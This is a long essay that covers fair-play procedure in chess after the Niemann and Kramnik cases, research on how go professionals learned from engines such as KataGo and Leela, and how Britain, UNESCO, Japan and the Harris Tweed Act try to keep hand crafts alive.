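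Chess.com then published a 72-page report concluding that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, some of them for prize money and the latest in 2020. Chess.com found some of his over-the-board results suspicious but had no direct proof that he had cheated in person. Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for at least $100 million, alleging defamation and an unlawful conspiracy to keep him out of chess. A federal judge dismissed the suit in June 2023, without holding a trial on whether he had cheated.

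The parties settled that August. Chess.com let Niemann play on the site again but stood by its report, and Carlsen acknowledged there was no determinative evidence that Niemann had cheated in their game. FIDE's disciplinary judges later fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason but cleared him of making a reckless accusation.

Niemann's record of online cheating gave people reason to suspect him, but it couldn't show what happened in St Louis. The settlement ended the litigation and let everyone play, which may have been the best available result. However, no independent body tested Chess.com's count in a hearing where Niemann's lawyers could question its analysts. The company had collected the evidence, judged it and published it while it was buying Carlsen's chess business. A site has to decide who can play in its own events, but it is poorly placed to judge a player's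 whole career.

### Vladimir Kramnik and the harm of false accusation

A false accusation damages a reserve, because honest players lose something they came for if every good result makes people suspect them. FIDE treats an allegation as an offence if the accuser had no acceptable grounds for reasonable suspicion. A player can still tell an arbiter privately during an event that someone needs watching.

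The largest such case concerns Vladimir Kramnik, a Russian former world champion. From late 2023, he posted statistics about named players, often from Chess.com's Titled Tuesday events, used phrases such as "Cheating Tuesdays", and invited readers to draw their own conclusions. His targets included the Czech grandmaster David Navara and Daniel Naroditsky, an American grandmaster and popular online teacher, who denied cheating. FIDE's management board complained about him in November 2025, and the Fair Play Commission did so in December.

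In FIDE's *Alleged bullying by GM Vladimir Kramnik* (2026), dated 3 July, three judges found Kramnik guilty on eight of eleven charges. They were unanimous on cyberbullying and on failing to act as a role model. They also found, by two to one, that he broke the rules on respect, harassment, psychological abuse, unjustified accusations, reckless accusations of cheating and cooperation with the investigation. They dismissed the charges on integrity, accountability and reputational harm, also by two to one.

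The judges banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended for a three-year probation, and ordered 12 months of unpaid service to chess. The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a €25,000 fine, but the judges held that the code doesn't allow both a ban and a fine for the same breach.

Kramnik argued that he had published accurate figures and asked for investigations, and that he wasn't responsible for the conclusions readers drew from the figures. The panel's majority replied that repeatedly linking named players to suspicious results can amount to an accusation even if the author never uses the word. Khaled Arfa, who chaired the panel, disagreed that publishing statistics was in itself an accusation, and cited the ruling that cleared Carlsen. Arfa is right that a rule against all unfavourable statistics would silence useful research. But Kramnik also told readers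 how to interpret the numbers, through slogans and sarcasm, and Arfa himself voted to convict him of cyberbullying.

The judges declined to rule on whether Kramnik's method works. The commission's experts, including Kenneth Regan, had rejected his use of winning streaks, accuracy scores and performance ratings. Regan also found no evidence of cheating in Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games. Kramnik answered that he studied "overperforming streaks", not winning streaks. Because he had not fully disclosed the method and refused to answer the panel's questions, the judges decided that the experts couldn't definitively prove it unreliable.

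The experts had good reason to be cautious about streaks. A player who wins 90 percent of their games, each independently of the last, should have about 15 winning streaks of 40 games or more in 10,000 games. Kramnik would therefore have to show how often his measure flags honest players.

Arfa thought it inconsistent for the majority to convict Kramnik for relying on a method whose validity it had left undecided. The majority's position is defensible, because someone who makes a public accusation needs good grounds at the time, and an untested method doesn't provide them even if it later turns out to work. The majority added that Kramnik's analysis might have justified a private inquiry but not public accusations.

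The decision also reflects poorly on FIDE. When the majority dismissed the integrity charge, they praised Kramnik for offering FIDE his system, an offer that came to nothing. They also noted that the complaints about events going back to 2023 came late and seemed to be prompted by distress over Naroditsky's death. If the posts were bullying, FIDE should have acted when players first complained about them.

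Naroditsky died in October 2025, aged 29. A toxicology report found that an accidental overdose had caused an abnormal heartbeat (Brown, 2026, *Chess federation suspends former world champion*). Naroditsky had said that the allegations had a lingering effect on him. The Fair Play Commission mentioned his death only for context, without implying a cause, and the judges did not find that Kramnik contributed to it. They found that at least one player had suffered panic attacks and withdrawn from competition.

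The verdict may still change. Kramnik appealed, alleging repeated procedural violations, and CAS set a hearing for 4 December 2026 (РИА Новости, *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE*, 2026). He has also sued FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000.

### What a fair procedure needs

People who suspect cheating need a private way to report it and an answer by a fixed date. FIDE asks its panels only to finish within a "reasonable time". A complainant who hears nothing for a year is more likely to name players online, though the delay doesn't excuse doing so. The federation should also act quickly against public accusations, without waiting for the accused to file a case while they are trying to play.

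Investigators should test their method on comparable honest players before they charge anyone, and include all the suspect's recent games in the analysis. The accused should get the data, the settings and the formula, along with money for an expert if they can't afford one. Anyone who relies on a web page should save a copy. In Kramnik's case the management board had supplied mostly links, and the judges set aside evidence that didn't meet their standard of reliability, partly because a page can change or disappear before an appeal.

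The people who search, investigate or run the event shouldn't judge the case. A small go association or craft guild may not have enough independent members, but it could borrow a panel from a neighbouring group. The panel should state its standard of proof before the hearing. Afterwards it should publish its reasons, including when it acquits, because an acquitted player will have to face the same opponents again.

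Until there is a verdict, a player accused on statistics alone should normally keep playing under closer supervision. If a federation has stronger evidence and needs to suspend someone at once, it can keep the suspension short, as the Korea Baduk Association did with its 30-day limit.

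## Training with machines: professional go after AlphaGo

The rules against engines apply only during a game, so professional go players can spend much of their time between games studying with programs. Whether this harms the skill that the rules protect depends on whether players learn to judge positions better or just remember more moves.

Researchers can study this more easily in go than in most fields. Records of professional games go back decades, programs stronger than any person arrived within about two years, and the same program can evaluate games from both 1950 and 2021.

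### How professionals train now

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, studies every morning with KataGo, a free go program that marks its recommended move with a blue spot. He rearranges the stones to work out why the program chose that move, and before a match he does this for most of his waking hours. Griffin (2026), in *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*, reprints most of Michelle Kim's MIT Technology Review feature about players like him.

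In any position, a program of this kind lists several good moves, each with an estimated chance of winning and a likely continuation. Before 2017, professionals got such judgements from one another, by replaying finished games together and arguing about what went wrong. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) quote Shin Jin-seo as saying these discussions have become "almost meaningless". A program shows at once that a move cut a player's chances of winning from 80 percent to 20.

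A 2022 Korean Baduk League study found that 37.5 percent of Shin Jin-seo's moves matched an AI's choice, compared with an average of 28.5 percent for all players. A professional makes roughly a hundred moves in a game, so Shin matches the AI on about nine more moves per game than the average player. He would probably have an above-average rate even if he had never used KataGo, since stronger players find the best move more often, as they do in chess.

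Other professionals found the change harder. Kim Chae-young, one of the best women in the game, told MIT Technology Review that she needed time to abandon everything she had learned. She said she now tries to develop a gut feeling for the program's moves more than to reason them out. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of go at Myongji University, says top players can imitate the moves but haven't yet deduced the principles behind them.

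Nam also thinks programs have helped women. The best training used to be practice with top male players, whose circles women found hard to enter. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, where she lost to Shin Jin-seo. In 2024 Kim Chae-young won the Korean league's postseason playoffs as the only woman in the field. Kim says that analysing men's games with AI showed her that men make mistakes too. The successes of two outstanding players can't establish how much the programs contributed, but Nam's explanation is plausible because anyone can practise with a free program.

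### Scoring 71 years of moves

In 2023 Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, scored more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. (This Shin is Minkyu Shin, a marketing researcher.) For each position, they had KataGo choose its own move and estimate the chance of winning after that move and after the one the professional played. Their decision quality index is

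DQI = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 52 percent chance of winning and the player's gives 49 percent, the player scores 97. A player who chooses the same move as KataGo scores 100. Shin and colleagues simulated 10,000 game patterns for each decision, or 58 billion in all, but covered only the first 60 moves of each game.

The index hardly changed from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. The gain for ordinary moves was about 0.6 percentage points. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the gains would add up to about 18 percentage points by move 60 against an opponent who had not improved.

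They also calculated a novelty index for each game by finding the first move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in their database, then subtracting that move's number from 60. A game that first became new on its tenth move has an index of 50. The index tends to fall over time because every game adds to the known sequences, but it jumped after AlphaGo as players began to depart from those sequences sooner.

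The regression gives only modest support for the suggestion in the paper's title that this novelty improved decisions. After allowing for the player and the stage of the game, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves before AlphaGo and 0.09 points lower afterwards. Novel moves improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by 0.6, but novel moves were still no better than the rest.

Each game also has only one novel move by this definition. An improvement of 1.1 points in one move out of 60 accounts for about 3 percent of the total gain. Novelty could have contributed more if it led to better moves later in the same game, but Shin and colleagues leave to future research whether novelty caused the improvement.

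### Before and after a strong program became public

Choi and colleagues focused on the years around February 2017, when an update of the program Leela gave the public its first go engine stronger than any person. They used a later program, Leela Zero, to score the first 30 moves of each of 24,973 professional games played between 2015 and 2019, for a total of 749,190 moves.

Before the release, professionals' moves gave up an average of 2.47 percentage points of winning chance compared with the program's best move. Afterwards, the average loss was 0.756 points smaller, a reduction of about 30 percent. Serious errors, which Choi and colleagues define as drops of at least 10 points, became about a third less common. Players also played the program's first choice more often, as one would expect if they had learned from it.

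Every professional could download Leela, so there was no control group. Choi and colleagues compared players below the median age, about 27, with older ones, assuming that younger players used the program more. The younger group improved by 0.2 to 0.27 of a point more than the older group. Chinese and Korean players also improved more than the Japanese, who had taken less interest in AlphaGo. Neither comparison isolates the program's effect, since young Korean professionals may differ from older Japanese ones in many other ways. But an earlier program, Crazy Stone, had produced no improvement when it came out in 2015. It was far weaker than professionals, so practice against a computer was probably not enough by itself.

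A smaller study, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), separated two stages of the programs' arrival, using 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. Play improved only slightly after AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, when players could see the program's moves but couldn't query it. It improved much more after October 2017, when Leela Zero let them enter any position and see the program's estimates and expected replies.

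Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn once they can observe an AI's "reasoning processes". That phrase overstates what players saw, which was a list of win rates and continuations without reasons. The advantage may simply have been that players could now use AI to analyze positions from their own games.

They tried to strengthen the case by looking at players doing military service, which Korea requires of men for 18 to 24 months. Soldiers had little access to the programs and showed no clear improvement, while other players improved. But soldiers could also play at most one tournament a month. They lost most of their practice against people as well as their access to AI, so the comparison can't show which loss mattered more.

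### Fewer opening patterns

Go players have developed standard corner sequences, called joseki, over centuries. Each is supposed to give both sides a fair result, and a player who knows one can follow it almost without thinking. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) traced these patterns in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021, defining each pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner.

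The patterns that had dominated before 2017 quickly fell out of use. The most popular pattern of the later period had almost never appeared before, but it soon made up 18.7 percent of those played. By the program's estimates, the new patterns were also better balanced, so players had good reason to switch. But they all switched to much the same ones. The four most common patterns had together made up 8 to 13 percent of those played for about 15 years, and that share rose to as much as 37 percent.

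Choi and colleagues also calculated a standard measure of concentration, the sum of the squared shares of all patterns. If n patterns are equally common, the sum is 1/n. It rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, so the variety of corner play fell from the equivalent of about 200 equally common patterns to about 20.

The best players converged most. In 2021 the ten leading patterns made up 66.8 percent of those started by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6 percent for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think strong players can make better use of an unexplained recommendation because they know how to play the moves that follow.

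One team could find more novelty while another found less variety because they measured different things. The novelty index depends on the order of moves over the whole board, while joseki are local. A game can therefore be new as a whole even if both players remember every part of it. Even 20 patterns for each of four corners can combine in 20 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 160,000 ways, before counting the order in which players start and interrupt them.

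Some players no longer find the opening interesting. Ke Jie, a leading Chinese professional, said in 2021 that seeing the same openings again and again was tiring and painful. Lee Sedol told MIT Technology Review that he learned go as an art and doesn't think copying moves from an answer key is still art. The unaided contest has partly moved to the middle of the game. Professionals now spend less of their clock time on the standard patterns and more on the later play that they can't prepare, according to Choi and colleagues.

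A go federation that wanted to bring it forward again could place the first few stones at random, as Chess960 shuffles the pieces. The federation would have to check that the positions were fair to both sides, or have the players play each one twice, swapping colours.

### Better judgement or better memory

In a 2023 study, Shin and colleagues tested whether memorisation could explain the improvement. When they removed the roughly 40 percent of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest still showed improvement. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, although by then 99 percent of games no longer matched any earlier game. Players' replies just after an opponent departed from the program's preferred line had improved as well. The researchers concluded that memorisation can't be the whole explanation.

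*Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, an essay by a competitive player who also teaches go, argues that these tests would suit chess better than go. A chess player's next move depends on the whole board, so a new position usually ends the memorised line. Early in a go game, the corners hardly affect each other, so players can keep using memorised corner patterns long after the full position has become new. In one example from practice, the full position was new by move 7, but neither player had made a locally unfamiliar move by move 36.

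The objection also weakens the other two tests. The author says that more than ten moves are often about equally good in the early game, and that professionals know most of them. A player can therefore play the program's third choice instead of its first and still be playing from memory, and an opponent who departs from the first choice may still be following a familiar pattern. The author estimates that a tournament player makes only five to ten real decisions before move 60.

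This is a strong criticism of the tests, though it doesn't prove that memory explains all of the improvement. Choosing which pattern suits the other three corners takes judgement, and players may have improved at that too. A better test would compare the quality of moves before and after 2017 in positions where no corner matched a pattern already on record. Researchers could build it from the databases they already have.

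### Whether play improved after move 60

The essay also claims that professionals have not improved after move 60, when most games are decided. If this is true, players have copied the program's openings without learning anything that helps them later in the game. The essay attributes this claim to the 2021 study by Shin and colleagues, and it has spread through online discussion of go and AI.

The 2021 study found a gain in moves 1 to 50 and none in moves 51 to 140. Shin and colleagues counted each player's moves separately, so a player's 50th move comes at about move 100 of the game. In a footnote to the 2023 study, they explain why they stopped scoring at move 60. That study therefore could not show whether later moves improved.

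In the 2021 data, players fell furthest short of the program between moves 30 and 60, which puzzled the essay's author because it seemed too early for the critical part of a game. The same difference in counting probably explains this. When both players' moves are counted, those are moves 60 to 120, where the author expects the hard decisions to come.

The evidence still doesn't agree on where the gains end. The table gives the results with the way each team counted.

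| Study | Moves counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues, 2021 | Each player's own | Gain up to 50, none visible from 51 to 140 |
| Shin and colleagues, 2023 | Both players' | Gains reported up to 50; scoring stopped at 60 |
| Choi and colleagues, 2025 | Both players' | Younger players' extra gain averaged 0.203 points over moves 1–30 and 0.050 over moves 1–180 |

The last row gives a rough estimate of how much more younger players improved than older ones after move 30. If both groups had improved equally after that move, the difference between them over 180 moves would have averaged 0.203 × 30/180, or 0.034 of a point per move. The reported average is 0.050, which implies a difference of about 0.02 of a point per move between moves 31 and 180. That is a tenth of the difference in the opening, and it may all have come before move 60. Both groups could also have improved equally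 later in the game without affecting these figures.

Game results also hint that younger professionals gained more from AI than older ones. They won 53.1 percent of their games against older players in 2015–16 and 58.5 percent in 2017–19. After controlling for the players and their ranks, Choi and colleagues attribute a rise of 2.4 percentage points to the period after Leela's release. Better opening moves explain only about a fifth of that rise. Younger players may also have improved in the middle game, or older players may have declined for reasons unrelated to AI.

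Win rates are also a poor measure of late play, because the effect of a one-point mistake on the win rate depends on how close the game is. If better openings now leave the players closer in score, an ordinary middle-game mistake will reduce a player's chance of winning by more than it used to, and this could hide a real improvement. The expected score, which Egri-Nagy and Törmänen used to detect cheats, would be the better measure here too.

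The claim about move 60 is therefore too precise, but the doubt behind it is reasonable. Professional games average about 216 moves, so even gains that extend to move 100 would fall within the first half, and nobody has shown a clear improvement in the second.

### Players who believe they are learning

The essay's author saw a more obvious failure to learn at an online go school that opened during the pandemic. Its practice league had no prizes or ratings, so the teachers didn't expect anyone to cheat. The author now estimates that about half of the students used an AI in at least one game and that one in ten did so regularly.

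Students who confessed mostly described curiosity or laziness. They would start an honest game, get stuck on a difficult move and look at the program already open on a second screen. Some were afraid of seeming incompetent in front of the school. Many felt they were still in control and improving, because they decided when to look and whether to accept the suggestion.

An acquaintance of the author reached the highest rank on a go server and explained in detail how studying with AI had made this possible. The author looked at his games and concluded that he was using a program in every one. The author has seen many such cases and thinks players who consult an engine tend to end up playing its first choice, because it is hard to stick to their own opinion after seeing a better one.

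These accounts come from one teacher's experience, and the estimate of how many students cheated depends partly on how well the teacher can recognise an engine's moves. They also concern amateurs who looked at a program during the game, whereas the studies concern professionals who had to play without one. But the mistake could affect honest study too, because a move often looks obvious once the program has marked it, and a player who agrees with it may not find a similar move alone later.

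Defenders of AI training reply that people have always learned go by copying stronger players. Students memorised joseki, and professionals took up a champion's new opening because the champion won with it. They understood the moves only later, if at all. On this view, KataGo is just the strongest player anyone has been able to copy.

The reply is right about how people begin, but it doesn't explain why the effect on variety was so much greater this time. In the 15 years before Leela, professionals had champions to imitate, yet the four most common patterns never made up more than 13 percent of the total. A human champion has rivals with different styles, and students can ask why a move works. A program has no such rivals and can't be asked for its reasons, and everybody can consult it about every position. Copying it may be an efficient way to begin, but players then have to work out more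 of the explanations themselves.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 in a series in Seoul, with a handicap that let him start with two black stones already on the board. According to Live in the Future, the Korea Baduk Association organised the series, The Korea Economic Daily hosted it, and it was the first official series that a professional had won against a leading go engine.

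Two stones are worth roughly 18 points, a very large lead between evenly matched professionals. The result is therefore consistent with programs being much stronger than people, but it suggests that the best human player can compete with a strong program in a serious match when given that lead. Lee Sedol had recalled losing to a program with the same handicap.

The newsletter article *go lives* reports that professionals often play casual two-stone games against the Chinese program FineArt, with a minute for each move, and that the program wins about 90 percent of them, or slightly less against the very best players. Someone with a 10 percent chance in each game would win at least two out of three only about 3 percent of the time. Shin Jin-seo's chances in each game in Seoul were probably better than 10 percent, perhaps because he prepared and took the games more seriously. But three games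 are too few to show that he was the favourite, since a player with a 25 percent chance in each would win at least two about 16 percent of the time.

KataGo has no single level of strength, because it plays better on faster hardware and with more time to search. An engine whose search assumes perfect replies may also play badly when giving a handicap, because it rates every move as losing and doesn't set the traps that a strong human would. Anyone comparing this series with another needs to know the engine's version, the hardware, the time per move and any adjustment for the handicap.

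The series is weak evidence about training. Memorised openings help less when the game starts with two extra stones, so Shin Jin-seo must have relied a good deal on his own judgement. But he had studied this program for years and may have known how it tends to play. There is also nobody to compare him with, because no champion from before 2016 took the same test.

Live in the Future says he won by doing the opposite of the engine-like play that made him famous. A player with an 18-point lead has good reason to do that, because giving up a point or two to keep the position simple can be the best way to win, even if the program rates another move higher.

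### Training that keeps players choosing for themselves

The simplest safeguard is to keep the program closed until a game is over. The player then reviews the game alone, marks the moves that seemed doubtful, and writes down an alternative and a reason for each before checking them with the program. This record of the player's thinking makes it harder to believe afterwards that the program's move was obvious.

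The evidence for this is indirect. Professionals couldn't consult programs during official games, but their openings still improved a great deal, so studying with them outside the game evidently works for openings. None of the studies compared players who wrote down their own judgement first with players who went straight to the program's answer.

There is somewhat better evidence, from chess, for playing whole games against a program. Choi and colleagues describe a study by Gaessler and Piezunka of about 20,000 chess players between 1970 and 2000. The study could make a comparison because chess computers became available in Western Europe from 1977 but in the Soviet Union only from 1989. Weaker players with few human training partners gained from using the computers. A go student without strong opponents nearby might gain in the same way, as long as no second program is suggesting moves.

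Teachers can also set positions from the middle of unfamiliar games and ask students to choose a move before seeing any evaluation. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind used puzzles to teach chess grandmasters new ideas extracted from AlphaZero, a program that also plays go. A research team chose those puzzles, but a go teacher could start with the positions where a student's judgement differs most from KataGo's evaluation.

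Students should discuss a game with another person before they turn to the program. Having to defend a move aloud shows a student whether they had a reason for it, even if Shin Jin-seo is right that professionals no longer need colleagues to find their mistakes. Schools should also use cameras when they want students to play practice games unaided. The essay's author found that cameras stopped nearly all AI use in online go events, even though a determined cheat could easily evade them.

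A go school could easily test the most important of these habits. It could randomly assign half its students to write their own review of each game before opening a program, and let the other half open the program as soon as the game ends. After three months, both groups would choose moves in unfamiliar middle-game positions without help, and the school would count the points their moves lost. If the groups did equally well, the school could drop the written reviews and let students play another game instead.

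## Protecting hand crafts with lists, funding and labels

A go federation can punish a player who uses a program, because every game has an opponent who may complain and officials who can investigate. A factory that sells gloves much more cheaply than someone making similar ones by hand breaks no rule, so the hand maker loses sales and has no official to complain to. Governments and charities that want hand crafts to continue have mostly tried to identify which are in danger, pay people to learn them, or help buyers recognise handmade goods.

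### The UK's Red List of Endangered Crafts

Heritage Crafts, a British charity, ranks crafts by how likely they are to survive into the next generation, much as conservationists rank threatened species. A heritage craft must use manual skill and knowledge of traditional materials, designs and techniques, and people must have practised it for at least two successive generations. Heritage Crafts' *Craft skills remain under threat with 20 new additions*, which announced the 2025 edition of the ranking, specifies manual skill "at the point of production". That seems to exclude someone who designs a chair and sends the file to a cutting machine, but it doesn't exclude machinery as such. The first edition, *The Radcliffe Red List of Endangered Crafts* (Bertram, 2017), even listed car manufacturing among the healthy crafts.

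The list has four categories. A craft is extinct if the last person in the UK to practise it stopped within the past generation. It is critically endangered if it is at serious risk of disappearing, perhaps because very few makers remain or they have no way to pass on the skill. An endangered craft still has enough makers to teach the next generation, but its future is in serious doubt. The rest are currently viable.

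Heritage Crafts decides each craft's category itself and has no fixed threshold. According to *The Red List of Endangered Crafts*, the charity's researchers contacted more than 900 organisations and individuals for the 2025 edition to ask about the number of makers and trainees and the problems they face. Bertram's rule of thumb was that a craft with fewer than five practitioners is probably critically endangered and one with more than 100 is probably viable. For crafts in between, the charity relies a good deal on what makers say. Makers have some incentive to give a pessimistic account, because a place on the list can lead to a grant.

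| Edition | Crafts assessed | Critically endangered | Endangered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Over 165 | 17 | 45 |
| 2019 | 212 | 36 | 70 |
| 2023 | About 260 | 62 | 84 |
| 2025 | 285 | 72 | 93 |

The 2019 figures come from the Heritage Crafts Association's *The HCA Red List of Endangered Crafts* (2019) and the 2023 figures from IHBC's *Heritage Crafts Red List of Endangered Crafts 2025 published* (2025). The number of crafts at risk rose from 62 to 165 in eight years, but the increase overstates the decline because the charity now examines more crafts and divides them more finely. Bertram had one entry for thatching and one for patchwork and quilting, and classed both as viable. The 20 additions in 2025 include Welsh thatching, Irish thatching and quilting in a frame, all critically endangered. Some of these narrower skills were probably just as scarce in 2017. Glove making is better evidence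 of decline because it went from viable to critically endangered under the same name.

The research is cheap. The first edition had a grant of £7,650, and the Pilgrim Trust gave £29,000 over two years towards the latest. Heritage Crafts doesn't have much more to spend on the crafts themselves. Its *Trustees' Report* (2025) lists 15 grants from the Endangered Crafts Fund in the year to June 2025, worth £29,747 in total, which would be £180 each if spread over every craft at risk. The charity also awarded 43 training bursaries averaging about £3,800, which might pay for a good course but not for a year's living costs.

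### Sieves and window glass

The survival of a craft can depend on one person. Before the first Red List came out, Wood announced in a blog post that Mike Turnock, the UK's last maker of sieves and riddles (coarse sieves), had found a successor. He was a lorry driver who had visited the workshop as a child, and Wood credited the Heritage Crafts Association with saving its first craft from extinction. The arrangement evidently didn't last, because the 2017 edition listed sieve and riddle making as extinct.

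That June Steve Overthrow, a woodturner in Somerset, read in the association's newsletter that sieve making was extinct, and decided to learn it because nobody else was doing it. He had made his tools by 2018 and opened a business in 2019, according to Homo Faber's *Steve Overthrow*. The 2019 edition listed the craft as revived. This is about as clear a success as a list can have, but people consider Overthrow the only traditional sieve maker in the country, so the craft is as vulnerable as it was under Turnock.

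Mouth-blown sheet glass, by contrast, went from critically endangered in 2021 to extinct in the 2023 edition of the list. To make it, a glassblower blows a cylinder, cuts it open and flattens it into a sheet. In 2021, one British company still made the glass, with one master and two trainees, the Contemporary Glass Society (2021) reported. The company, English Antique Glass, stopped in 2022 under pressure to reduce its workshop space, according to Culture in Crisis. BBC News' *Heritage Crafts* reported that the firm still hoped to resume production.

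By May 2025, Heritage Crafts was funding the glassblower Elliot Walker to revive the craft, though its *Categories of risk* still lists it as extinct. The company already had two trainees, so a bursary for a third would not have helped. It needed an affordable place to put a furnace. Funders should therefore find out what is stopping a craft from continuing before they offer to pay for training.

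### What the UNESCO convention requires

UNESCO's *Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage* (2003), a treaty between governments, obliges each member state to take "the necessary measures" to safeguard living heritage on its territory. Each state must draw up at least one inventory of that heritage with the help of the communities concerned, keep it up to date, and report periodically to an international committee. It need only "endeavour" to take more expensive measures, such as strengthening training institutions and running education programmes. Since a government largely decides for itself which measures are necessary, it can meet its most definite duties by publishing an inventory and sending in its reports, without paying makers or keeping machines out of any trade.

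Bertram had argued that if the UK joined the treaty, the government would have to put significant money into research like the Red List. The UK ratified it in 2024 but chose a cheaper method, in which communities write their own entries. The UK National Commission for UNESCO's *UK Living Heritage Inventory* describes separate inventories for England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, with a panel in each nation to check that entries meet the criteria and have the community's consent. According to the UK Government's *From cheese rolling to bagpiping*, submissions closed on 27 March 2026, and ministers aimed to launch the first inventory that summer. In April, the Morris Federation, a body of traditional dancers, told members to expect the listings in four to six months (*UNESCO Living Heritage*, 2026).

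Internationally, a committee of 24 states keeps two main lists. The Representative List is meant to raise awareness of living heritage in general, while the urgent safeguarding list is for traditions at risk of dying out. A state normally has to request an urgent listing. The listing makes the tradition eligible for international help, such as experts, training or equipment, but the state usually has to share the cost.

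In New Delhi in December 2025, the committee added 11 traditions to the urgent list and 53 to the Representative List (EAFF's *UNESCO adds 67 new elements to the Intangible Cultural Heritage Lists*, 2025). The urgent additions included Đông Hồ woodblock printing from Viet Nam and the boreendo, a hollow clay instrument from Pakistan (UN News, 2025). The next year, in Xiamen, the committee added only three traditions to the urgent list and 56 to the Representative List, including Chinese cuisine, which is in little danger of disappearing (Xinhua's *UNESCO meeting in China adds 60 elements to intangible cultural heritage lists*, 2026). Governments seem to want recognition for their traditions more than help saving them, and some may not want to admit that a tradition is dying while they are in power.

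UNESCO reports some successes. When it first listed Yimakan, the storytelling of China's Hezhen minority, only five people could still perform certain parts. DW reports that school and community programmes revived the practice, and that the committee has moved it off the urgent list. The improvement may be real, but the evidence in such cases comes largely from the government that ran the programme. Storytellers also don't have to compete with cheaper factory goods, as weavers do, so the case is weak evidence that the same approach would work for weaving.

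### Japan's stipends and craft subsidies

Japan has run two systems for decades. Under a 1950 law, the Agency for Cultural Affairs designates important craft techniques and recognises the people who have mastered them, popularly known as living national treasures. It has long paid each of them two million yen a year, or about 13,000 dollars, to maintain their skill and train successors. It also supports some groups of makers. Only about a hundred people, including performers, receive the stipend at a time, so it can preserve a technique at the highest level but not an industry.

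Under a 1974 law meant to protect the industry, the economy ministry, METI, designates crafts that meet five requirements. *What is a traditional craft?* first requires that people use the product mainly in everyday life, which includes weddings and seasonal festivals. The other requirements concern hand production, traditional techniques, traditional materials and a cluster of producers in one area. Producers of a designated craft can use the name "traditional craft", and their associations can apply for subsidies if the ministry approves a plan, for example to train successors or find new customers. METI (2024) counted 243 designated crafts that October.

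Japan for Sustainability, an environmental group, reports that output nevertheless fell from a peak of 540.6 billion yen in 1983 to about 200 billion some two decades later, when there were around 100,000 workers. That is about two million yen per worker before paying for materials, roughly the same as a living national treasure's stipend. The group estimated that makers would need five times as much to live comfortably. The Japan Economic Foundation also reports that the number of firms and craftspeople has dropped sharply since the law came in.

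Some crafts have done much worse than average. Output of hand-drawn Kyo Yuzen, a Kyoto method of dyeing silk for kimonos, has fallen to 0.6 percent of its 1970 volume, and 70 percent of its artisans are over 70, according to makers' federation figures reported by Nikkei Asia. Machine printing took some of that trade, but Japanese people also stopped wearing kimonos every day, which a training subsidy can't change.

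The Japan Times (2025) describes the opposite problem, in which buyers around the world want Japanese crafts but there are too few artisans to supply them. Both accounts can be true, since a lacquer workshop may have a waiting list while a dyer has no orders. But workshops could offer young people better wages if customers were willing to pay enough, so a shortage of makers that lasts for years usually means that prices are still too low.

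Output might have fallen faster without the 1974 law, so these figures don't show that it failed. METI designated the crafts at different times over half a century, so researchers could use its records to check whether a craft's output and number of trainees improved after designation, compared with similar crafts not yet designated. A better measure for the stipend would be how many holders left a successor who could do the same work.

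### Harris Tweed and the steps that must stay manual

A label costs taxpayers much less, provided buyers will pay extra for what it certifies. The UK's *Harris Tweed Act 1993* reserves the name "Harris Tweed" for cloth that meets a legal definition. Factories anywhere can weave similar tweed under another name, whereas India bars factories from weaving the textiles it reserves for handlooms.

| Step | Where it must happen | Must it be done by hand? |
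|---|---|---|
| Growing the wool | Anywhere, but it must be pure virgin wool | Not applicable |
| Dyeing and spinning | Outer Hebrides | No |
| Weaving | An islander's home in the Outer Hebrides | Yes |
| Finishing | Outer Hebrides | No |

Mills on the islands can therefore spin the yarn by machine and wash and press the finished cloth. If Parliament had required hand spinning as well, the cloth would have cost far more, since one weaver can use all the yarn that several hand spinners make. The definition also excludes some hand weavers, who can't use the name if they work in Yorkshire or in a shared workshop on the islands.

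These choices fit the law's purpose. The Act describes Harris Tweed as the main source of private-sector work in the islands, and it created a public body, the Harris Tweed Authority, to further the industry "as a means of livelihood" for islanders. Weaving at home spreads the income among households, many of which also work a small farm. A guild that cared mainly about preserving old techniques would have reserved different steps for handwork, probably starting with spinning.

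The Act doesn't define "handwoven". Harris weavers power their looms with pedals instead of a motor, but the loom does much of the work of passing the yarn across. Anyone copying the Act should say in the definition whether the weaver must power the loom, pass the yarn across by hand, or both, because a manufacturer with a cheaper loom will eventually ask whether its cloth qualifies.

Inspection depends on finishing, the last step in making Harris Tweed. The Harris Tweed Authority's *Definition of Harris Tweed®* includes stamping in the finishing, along with washing, drying and pressing, and all of it has to happen on the islands. All the cloth must therefore pass through an island finisher, where inspectors can examine it before it gets the Orb, the mark that buyers look for. This is much easier than tracking down scarves in shops, but an inspector at a mill can't see who wove the cloth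 or whether they used a motor, so somebody also has to visit the weavers. The yarn records would help an inspector choose whom to visit, such as a household that returns more cloth than one person could weave in the time.

The Authority or anyone in the industry can ask a court to order someone to stop selling false Harris Tweed. The court can also make an order against someone who only holds the cloth for sale. The Authority funds its work by charging for use of its trade mark, and an official can reduce the charge if it is excessive.

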